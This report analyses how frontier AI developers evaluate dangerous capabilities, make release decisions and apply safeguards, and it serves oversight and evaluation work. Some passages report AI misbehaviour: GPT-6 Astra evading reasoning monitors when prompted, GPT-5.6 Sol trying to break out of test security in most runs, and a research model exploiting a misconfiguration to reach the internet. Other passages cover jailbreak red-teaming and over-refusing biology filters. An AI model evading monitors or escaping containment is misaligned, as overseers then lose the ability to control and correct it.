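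A score also means little without a human baseline. In its report on chemical and biological tests, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the others. The missing baseline had hidden a worrying result. The comparison was slightly unfair to the experts, because on one virology test they had to find every correct statement while the model had to choose only one answer.

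### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates a safe model from a dangerous one. This can happen well below 100%. Anthropic treats a score of 22.1% or more on the Virology Capabilities Test as notable, because that is the experts' average. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. Any model near that level far exceeds the threshold, so its result can hardly affect the decision. The test also can't reliably rank these models. Under Anthropic's older testing software, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, the reverse of their current order.

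Cyber tests can saturate even faster. Both Astra models beat AISI's new Zero Energy range in every completed run, so the range can already separate them only by time and cost. A high score can also have a less worrying cause. Cisco's chief AI scientist told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test.

A test's format affects how soon it saturates. When OpenAI used an easier, single-answer version of the virology test, o3 and o1 both scored 59%. Reed and colleagues point out that when SecureBio used the version that requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Tests with several grades of success also take longer to saturate. In Anthropic's test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 both found flaws in about 79% of trials, but Mythos 5.1 reached the highest of five grades of attack on 17 targets, while Opus 5 reached it on four.

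A saturated test can still clear a weak model that scores badly, but for the strongest models developers have to rely more on human judgement, sometimes from very few people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. Only three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them. Two rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that split, but an average of three such ratings would be almost meaningless.

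### What a checkable report contains

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, or 23 if each set of alternatives, such as human and automated marking, counts as one. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report gets full, partial or no credit on each criterion. The information has to be in the report itself, so a reference to an earlier system card doesn't count.

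The table compares some of STREAM's criteria with what Anthropic published in September 2026, mainly about its three automated tests related to known biological weapons.

| Group | What STREAM asks for | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The attack in question, the score that would matter, a sample question | The attack and a threshold for each test, but no sample question |
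| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, and how testers marked the answers | Known faults in the marking of one test; no number of questions for the virology test |
| Elicitation | The exact version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits | Several scores from an earlier version without safeguards, not identified individually |
| Performance | Average scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs | Averages and margins of error, but no number of runs |
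| Baseline | Human scores, and who the people were | The experts' average for the virology test, but no human scores for the other two |
| Interpretation | A conclusion, what would have changed it, and any disagreements | A conclusion, with the split among the chemistry experts |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, published the same month, did better on some of these points. It gives the size of each main biology question set, a comparison figure, and scores under both ways of counting refusals. Anthropic reported only that its model without safeguards still refused or underperformed on "a small fraction" of sensitive biology tasks.

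Both companies could fill many of the gaps by copying each other. Reed and colleagues found the same in spring 2025, when they compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met fully or partly by at least one report, but the coverage of any single test usually met far fewer. The best coverage of a single test met five of 19 applicable criteria in the Gemini report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 11 of 20 in the o3 report. No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues were applying a standard they had helped to write, but they let the companies challenge the marks before publication. The reports also predated STREAM, so the companies had not broken a promise to follow it.

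A developer could get full marks on STREAM by perfectly describing a badly designed test, so a high score doesn't show that the tests were good or that the model is safe. The first version also covers only benchmarks, such as question sets, and not trials with people or experts' attempts to misuse a model. Epoch AI found that question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. It considered the other tests to be reported in too little detail to interpret, so STREAM leaves out the tests that most need a reporting standard.

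### Developers marking their own work

Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself, which is normal in the industry but means that the company that profits from a release also grades the tests. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and to Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for years. These cases show why regulators shouldn't rely on a company's summary of its own results, though they aren't evidence that AI companies are doing the same.

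Developers reply that full disclosure could cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) warns that details of biological tests could draw attention to ways of misusing AI, and proposes three tiers of disclosure, with only some information going to the public. The Forum represents the companies that would have to disclose, but the concern is reasonable, because a detailed test question about a dangerous virus could help an attacker, and so could a full account of how testers got past a safeguard.

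This argument doesn't justify most of the gaps in the table. The number of questions, the number of runs, the refusal rate and the version tested would hardly help someone make a weapon. Even a sample question can be published with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in 2024. For hazardous details, STREAM gives full credit if the developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms in the report what it saw.

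The arrangement works only if the developer can't use secrecy to hide bad results. SecureBio lets companies identify confidential business information before it publishes a report, but doesn't let them remove unfavourable findings. It also tells readers whether anything it withheld would affect the conclusions. A reader can look for the same statement in a developer's own system card, and should give the results less weight if it isn't there.

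## From test results to a release decision

When test results are uncertain, the leading developers have mostly, since 2025, added stronger safeguards if they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a capability threshold, rather than waiting for tests to show that the model is dangerous. They then usually release it.

### Showing danger and ruling it out

Suppose a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards if a model would raise a criminal group's chance of success above 10%. Its tests suggest a figure of 7%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 15%. A company that waits for proof that the model exceeds the limit would release it without the safeguards, while a more cautious company would add them because the tests haven't ruled that out. If a larger trial narrowed the range to between 5% and 9%, both companies would release the model without the stronger safeguards.

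Developers became more cautious partly because question sets could no longer rule out danger and laboratory trials took too long. Omitting a necessary filter could also do far more harm than adding an unnecessary one, since the omission could help someone kill thousands of people, while the unnecessary filter would frustrate a biologist with a legitimate question.

A less flattering reason is that a precautionary rating is a small burden for a company that has already built the safeguards, because it can still release the model. With that rating in place, the company has little commercial reason to pay for a trial that would show whether the model is dangerous. But it still has to show that the model falls below the next threshold, where the required safeguards are more expensive, so a reviewer should examine that claim most closely.

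### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Opus 4 met the second condition because its result in Anthropic's small planning trial was too close to the company's limit.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections while saying it had not determined whether the model needed them. The previous level, ASL-2, covered training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could act quickly because it had started preparing the ASL-3 protections before it had a model that required them.

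Critics objected that Anthropic released Opus 4 without publicly defining the next level, ASL-4. Its first policy, from September 2023, had promised a definition by the time the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic said it had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, pointing to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. Without a public definition, outsiders couldn't see what protections a more capable model would receive, though this doesn't undermine the decision to protect Opus 4.

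### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to release a model with High capability only after safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High capability and switched on the safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was the first OpenAI product with that rating for biology.

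In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, endorsed the precautionary rating and the detailed system card as practices for other developers to follow. It left open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse without obstructing useful work.

The agent had done about as well on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as earlier models such as o3, which the company had released without the High rating. The new rating therefore reflected OpenAI's greater caution more than a jump in measured ability, which raises the question of whether the company should have acted sooner. An agent's ability to carry out tasks might partly justify the different rating.

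The decision also meant that OpenAI had to show its safeguards would stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Previously, it had been able to argue that its models couldn't give novices much help.

The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI used nearly the same wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5. In December 2025, it reported that it was assuming new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025), and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that multiple developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

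As more models are rated High by default, the rating becomes less informative about each one. A board member who reads that a model is rated High can conclude that the company has promised safeguards, but needs the test results to learn whether the model is more dangerous than the previous one.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities." It gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The partners, including Amazon Web Services, formed a consortium called Project Glasswing to strengthen existing software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

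*Overview*, a summary of the system card, says that Anthropic restricted the model because of its cyber abilities, although the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it. Anthropic was therefore stricter than its own rules required, but an outsider could not have held the company to this choice, and the policy set no test for when to end the restriction.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, compared Anthropic's decision in *Claude Mythos* with OpenAI's initial refusal in 2019 to release GPT-2, a text generator that turned out to be harmless. He considered Anthropic's decision much better founded because its model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, while OpenAI had worried in general terms about what GPT-2 might do.

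OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which did about as well on cyber tests, so one company's restraint may give defenders only a few weeks or months of extra time.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, August to November 2026

OpenAI first applied the "cannot rule out" standard to Critical, its highest cyber threshold, while Astra was still in development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on early tests, that it couldn't rule out Astra reaching that level. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

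By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Its experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and turn them into working attacks. The company said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold and that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with access for other vetted defenders to follow.

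The rating itself was fairly cautious, because the outside evaluator Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The case for release was more open to question. OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking systems without being asked. One protection against the second is software that reads the model's written reasoning and can stop its work. OpenAI disclosed that Astra controlled that reasoning better than its predecessor, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. AISI also found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of the model working as an agent.

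OpenAI replied that it relies mainly on training the model to behave well, with monitoring as a second layer. It had built a test in which models given very hard tasks could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but six days after the release OpenAI added a caveat to its system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company should have included it when it published the results.

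OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same Critical rating in November. It also rated the model High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. GPT-6 Astra had not reached that level. OpenAI had held back the model in between, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. In September, OpenAI sold anyone with an account a model that was probably better at cyberattacks. Both companies could have been right if OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. A capability rating can't show whether they were, so the release decision now depends mainly on evidence about the safeguards.

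### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can find the weakest part.

In the earlier example of a criminal gang attacking a port, the main claim might be that releasing the model won't materially raise the gang's chance of success. If tests show that the model can't find flaws in port software, those results may be enough to support the claim. If the developer can't rule out that ability, it has to show that filters block the gang's requests, that identity checks keep the gang from using the version for vetted users, and that nobody can easily steal the weights.

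A reviewer also needs to check whether the protections could fail together. Suppose the gang needs three pieces of help and the filter misses 10% of requests. If each miss is independent, the gang has a 0.1% chance of getting all three on its first try. But if the gang has a 10% chance of finding one trick that works every time, its chance of getting all three is at least 10%, a hundred times higher. OpenAI reasons this way about biology. It worries less about a single answer getting through because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. It also accepts that some reusable ways around the safeguards probably exist, and tries to make them slow and difficult to find.

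In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complexity. An AI developer's safety case is therefore an argument to examine, and it deserves more weight if someone with no stake in the release has tried to refute it.

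### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), divides a model's life into three stages. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. EconoTimes described the main conditions.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers, with no live internet access during training | Whether teams of models can break out; monitors track all activity by the most capable models |
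| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Beforehand, whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Customers and their systems | Further safety tests, alerts from employees' use, and outside tests of the model and its protections against misuse |

This arrangement helps address harms that a review only at release would come too late to prevent, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. It also gives the company evidence from real use before customers get the model. But employees use a model differently from criminals, so a period of internal use without incidents is better evidence about the model's own behaviour than about misuse.

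In September 2026, after OpenAI had tightened controls on its research systems, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Monitors caught it, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI didn't claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

### Companies rewriting their own rules

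Developers set out their thresholds, tests and safeguards in frontier AI frameworks, which they write themselves and can revise. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added more detailed reports on safeguards. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, and that it would announce any such adjustment publicly. AI News attributed this provision to growing competitive pressure.

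The Decoder noted that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". Automation can speed up question sets and cyber exercises, but it helps much less with trials in which people have to learn laboratory work.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that less careful rivals would set the pace if it did. Its chief executive, Amodei, later defended continuing on broader grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and writes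 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei hopes that a leading company can start a "race to the top" by showing rivals that careful practices are possible and attract staff, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's approach encourages others to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety, and considers the company's version of the top "woefully inadequate".

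Anthropic's argument is strongest when a less careful rival really would take the place of a company that paused. But a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and the company is then under the greatest pressure to conclude that its rivals' actions justify going ahead. If several companies reason this way, one can lower its standard because of a competitor, which then lowers its own in response. A clause that allows such changes should at least specify what evidence about rivals is enough and who outside the company will check it.

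Companies may also have more than one set of rules at a time. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to meet California and European Union law. The new framework covers models as those laws define them, and the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A reviewer therefore has to ask which document a release decision relied on.

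### Anthropic's pauses in November 2026

Anthropic chose to pause alone nine months after dropping its commitment to do so. In the same November essay, Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI.

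Holding back a release limits misuse by customers, while the training delay gives Anthropic time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

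The pauses show that a leading company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, which weakens the argument that acting alone is pointless. But Anthropic alone decides how long they last. For the release pause, a board member should ask how well the filters must perform before it ends, and whether the company set that standard before testing the filters.

### Who signs off, and what record remains

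At OpenAI, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. The company's leaders make the decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model needed stronger protections. Anthropic's current policy also requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the decision relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk.

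In each case, people responsible for the company's commercial success make the final decision. An advisory group can still restrain them, especially if its advice is on record and they have to explain why if they reject it.

The public sees much less than the decision-makers do. OpenAI's system card for Astra summarizes the Safeguards Report, and the company withholds details that might help attackers. A regulator investigating a release would want the full reports, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and any dissent, with dates showing that they came before the decision. OpenAI's employees can propose a safety incident for public disclosure, but disagreements go to the same group.

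System cards can also change after release. By the end of September, OpenAI had revised Astra's on three dates, adding the caveat about reliability, correcting some health results and replacing a chart. The company published a log of the changes. Someone judging the release decision later should obtain the original card, because a caveat added afterward doesn't show what the company took into account at the time.

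## The safeguards developers use and the evidence that they hold

A developer that can't show its model is harmless has to show that its safeguards will prevent the harm. The leading companies use several safeguards together, so one can stop a request that another misses. Some change the model itself, while others run on the developer's computers and give no protection if someone runs a copy of the model elsewhere.

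| Safeguard | What it is for | Main cost | Does it still work once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Getting the model to turn down harmful requests | Some refusals of legitimate requests | Partly, because users can retrain the model |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Blocking dangerous exchanges that the model doesn't refuse | Computing, delay and false alarms | Only if the person running the model installs them |
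| Account monitoring and bans | Spotting suspicious patterns over many requests | Staff time and users' privacy | No |
| Trusted access | Keeping risky abilities for vetted users | Slow vetting, and the exclusion of some legitimate users | No |
| Staged release | Finding problems while few people have the model | Delay | Only before publication |
| Removing hazardous training data | Making the model less capable of harm | Possible loss of useful knowledge | Yes, unless users retrain the model |
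| Protecting the weights | Stopping thieves from running the model without safeguards | Security work and less convenient research | No |

### Trained refusals

Developers train a model on examples of good responses, including refusals, and then reward it for responses that people or other AI systems prefer. For subjects with both good and bad uses, they can also teach it to give a limited answer, such as explaining a type of cyberattack without writing the code for one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this training changes a model's behavior but doesn't remove its abilities, so further training can undo the change.

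In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1's refusals with harmful requests on 16 subjects in seven languages. With no filters and no standing instructions, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, failing about once in 19 requests. With the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, it failed about once in 210, but it also refused 0.34% of harmless requests, up from none. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and the subjects include illegal drugs and eating disorders, so the failure rate doesn't show how often the model would help with a weapon.

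BioTIER, a set of 542 questions written by 15 specialists with doctorates, measures refusals in biology alone. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes three groups of questions:

- 249 ask for the most dangerous information, which a model should give to nobody.
- 149 concern risky research, which a model should discuss only with verified researchers.
- 144 concern harmless biology, some of it close to dangerous subjects, and a model should answer them all.

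A model that refused everything would get full marks on the first two groups and none on the third. SecureBio ran the test on 52 models from ten developers. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the questions it should have refused, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless questions. The lowest score on those was 75%, or 36 wrong refusals out of 144, mostly on questions close to the boundary.

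The most cautious models answered somewhat fewer harmless questions, but a developer can sometimes avoid that trade-off. When Google added automatic refusals to the programming interface for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, and it answered as many harmless ones as before.

BioTIER does not yet test whether a model resists jailbreaks, which are ways of getting it to give help that its safeguards should block, though SecureBio plans to add such tests. A high score is therefore better evidence about casual misuse than about a determined attacker. Developers also have reason not to rely on refusals alone, since the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested had almost stopped refusing one kind of dangerous request.

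### Filters on questions and answers

A filter is a separate program that examines what users ask, what the model answers, or both. Anthropic uses two filters in sequence to guard against the use of Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks. The first, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and flags exchanges that seem related to cybersecurity. The second, another AI model, examines the flagged exchanges, and the company combines the two results to decide whether to block them.

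This arrangement saves computing. If the second filter added 20% to the computing needed for each answer it checked, running it on every answer would raise total computing by 20%. If a probe that added 0.5% screened every request first and passed on only one in 20, the total would rise by 1.5%, and most users would never wait for the second check.

Those figures are invented, but the Frontier Model Forum ranks the real options in the same order. Probes are the cheapest and fastest, purpose-trained filters cost more and add more delay, and general language models instructed to act as filters add the most delay. Smaller filters are cheaper but less accurate. Developers typically have to retrain a probe for each new version of a model.

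When Anthropic's cyber filters block a request, most of its products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Legitimate users still get an answer, and attackers get no more help than the older model would give. The filters fired consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. The tests support that conclusion for people who don't hide what they want, but for anyone else the conclusion depends on how well the filters resist deliberate attack.

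The filters also make the product worse at ordinary work. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1 but has stricter safeguards, so the difference between their scores shows how much those safeguards reduce performance. The blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a coding test whose tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

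### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

Suppose one request in a million is harmful, and a filter catches it but also wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests. The filter would block about 5,000 legitimate requests for each harmful one. If the developer cut the error rate to 0.05%, the filter would still block about 500 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

A single blocked request is therefore almost no evidence of bad intent, and a company that banned everyone whose request it blocked would ban thousands of innocent customers. Blocking can still be worthwhile if the harmful request could contribute to mass deaths and the other 5,000 people lose only a few minutes.

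How large the problem appears also depends on whether the developer counts requests or sessions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If each session contained ten requests, a filter that wrongly blocked 0.5% of requests would interrupt 4.9% of sessions. Both figures would be accurate, but the per-request figure would make the problem look about ten times smaller.

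A filter with a low overall block rate can still block a large share of one group's requests. If 1% of all requests concern biology and the filter blocks no other kind, an overall block rate of 0.5% means that it blocks half of all biology requests.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task, and the blocking became a running joke.

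In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the filter. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually get through, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. As a safety margin, the filter also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

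Anthropic defended the broad filter by saying that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. This defence is reasonable, because programmers and accountants got the model sooner and biologists still had the older one. The report on the August change is less satisfactory, because Anthropic gave a figure for the drop in false alarms but none for how often the new filter catches harmful requests, saying only that it would "still generally trigger" for them. A reader needs both figures, because a developer can always reduce false alarms by making a filter less sensitive.

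### Attacking the safeguards before release

Developers also pay outsiders to try to defeat their safeguards. For Fable 5.1's cyber protections, Anthropic reported three such efforts:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, some written by hand and some automated, and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
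- Gray Swan had an automated attacker ask about 100 harmful subjects and 100 with both good and bad uses. It got useful information on two, both from the second group.

Outside testers have nonetheless found weaknesses in the deployed safeguards of leading developers.

Anthropic judges how serious a jailbreak is by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily other people could find it. This is more useful than counting jailbreaks, because a trick that works once on a minor task matters far less than one that works on everything and spreads online. The company found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and called defeating its safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

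Seventy-four hours is a modest test of that claim, because ten people could do that much testing in one working day. But an ordinary customer who sent thousands of requests for attack code would risk losing their account long before finishing. The number of hours also means little unless readers know how skilled the testers were.

Anthropic also runs an automated test that makes it easier to compare models. An AI model without safeguards plays the attacker and has up to 400 calls to the protected model to achieve a definite goal. A program then checks whether it succeeded. Anthropic runs the test eight times on each protected model. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5, which matters because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. But an automated attacker may miss something that a patient human would find.

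### Watching accounts and banning users

A filter checks one exchange at a time, whereas account monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a user who asks many questions in an hour about increasingly specific attack techniques, where no single question would trigger a filter.

By monitoring how many alarms each account sets off, a developer could also let single alarms pass and investigate accounts with many. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of requests at random, a legitimate user who makes 100 requests has about a one in 6,000 chance of causing five or more alarms. An attacker who makes 100 requests and sets off the filter half the time would cause about 50.

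The weakness in this reasoning is that false alarms aren't random. A virologist doing ordinary work may set off the filter repeatedly and look much like an attacker. Somebody therefore has to examine the account, which is slow, expensive and intrusive. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’* notes that Google DeepMind has a team that investigates suspicious activity on its models. A reviewer could ask such a team how many accounts it investigated, how many it banned, and how long a harmful account stayed open.

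### Trusted access and staged release

Trusted access is partly a response to false alarms. If a company knows that a user is a virologist at a hospital, it can loosen the filters for that person without loosening them for everyone. Anthropic now sells each of its most capable models in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations doing useful work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded.

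Vetting can fail because applicants can fake credentials, people change jobs, and a respectable organisation can employ someone malicious. Checking many applicants by hand is hard, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements. Vetted users also get looser filters, so wrongly approving someone removes some of the protection that would have limited the damage. A developer could give outsiders some idea of how well its vetting works by publishing how many applicants it rejects and how often it later withdraws access.

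In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and adds more as it gains confidence in the safeguards. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities. A developer can also stage the release by subject, as Anthropic did when it opened Fable 5 to everyone but initially blocked biology. Both approaches let a company find mistakes while they affect fewer people or subjects. Only staging by users gives defenders extra time, and only if they are in the early group.

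### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the filters, monitoring or vetting, so all of those safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure. The weights of a large model can fit on a portable drive. The published weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast.

Companies can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, 1.4 terabytes would take about 16 days to copy, which would give security staff time to notice. Companies can also limit which employees have access and require two people to approve any transfer. These measures mostly burden the companies' own researchers, who need to use the weights every day.

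Developers have to prevent both outsiders and the model itself from taking the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security and isolated test environments among the measures for blocking harmful actions by models inside the company.

The public has less evidence about the security of model weights than about refusals or filters, because a detailed description of the security controls would help a thief. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of stolen frontier weights, but this is only weak evidence that the controls work, since a company might not notice or disclose a theft. A regulator would have to see the security tests in private.

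### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

All of these measures leave the dangerous ability in the model. A developer can instead limit what the model learns by removing hazardous material from the training data. Researchers are also working on ways to make a finished model forget what it has learned, but in February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said that methods for limiting a model's cyber abilities were largely experimental and not widely used.

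Moonshot, a Beijing company, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it introduced in October 2026. It did so amid growing fears that increasingly autonomous AI could make hacking much worse, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot also trained a version that kept the material and compared the two on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

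| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. The score rose by 48 points, and would have risen by 57 without the removal. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

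The effect was probably small because breaking into software requires many of the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep those. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, so any loss in ordinary coding ability seems to have been modest. Removing data might work better in biology, where more of the danger comes from specialised knowledge that most users never need.

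Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, because DeepSeek's model scored higher than the released version and lower than the uncut one. This is a marginal-risk argument, with the usual weakness that each company can use the previous company's release to justify its own. It would also help to know which tasks the model lost, because the removal did more good than the 9.5-point drop suggests if they were the hardest ones, and less if they were easy ones that attackers can do anyway.

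### Why open-weight models have fewer safeguards

Moonshot changed the training data partly because it had few other options. Filters, account monitoring and identity checks don't cover the copies that people download, and Moonshot can't recall those copies. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide after US officials raised concerns about its safeguards, and restored it on 1 July with a new filter (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Moonshot could withdraw Kimi and restore it with a new filter only on its own servers.

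Developers that publish a model's weights can still do a short staged release. Moonshot began offering K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and set a deadline of 4 November for publishing the weights, which left it up to 12 days to decide against publishing them.

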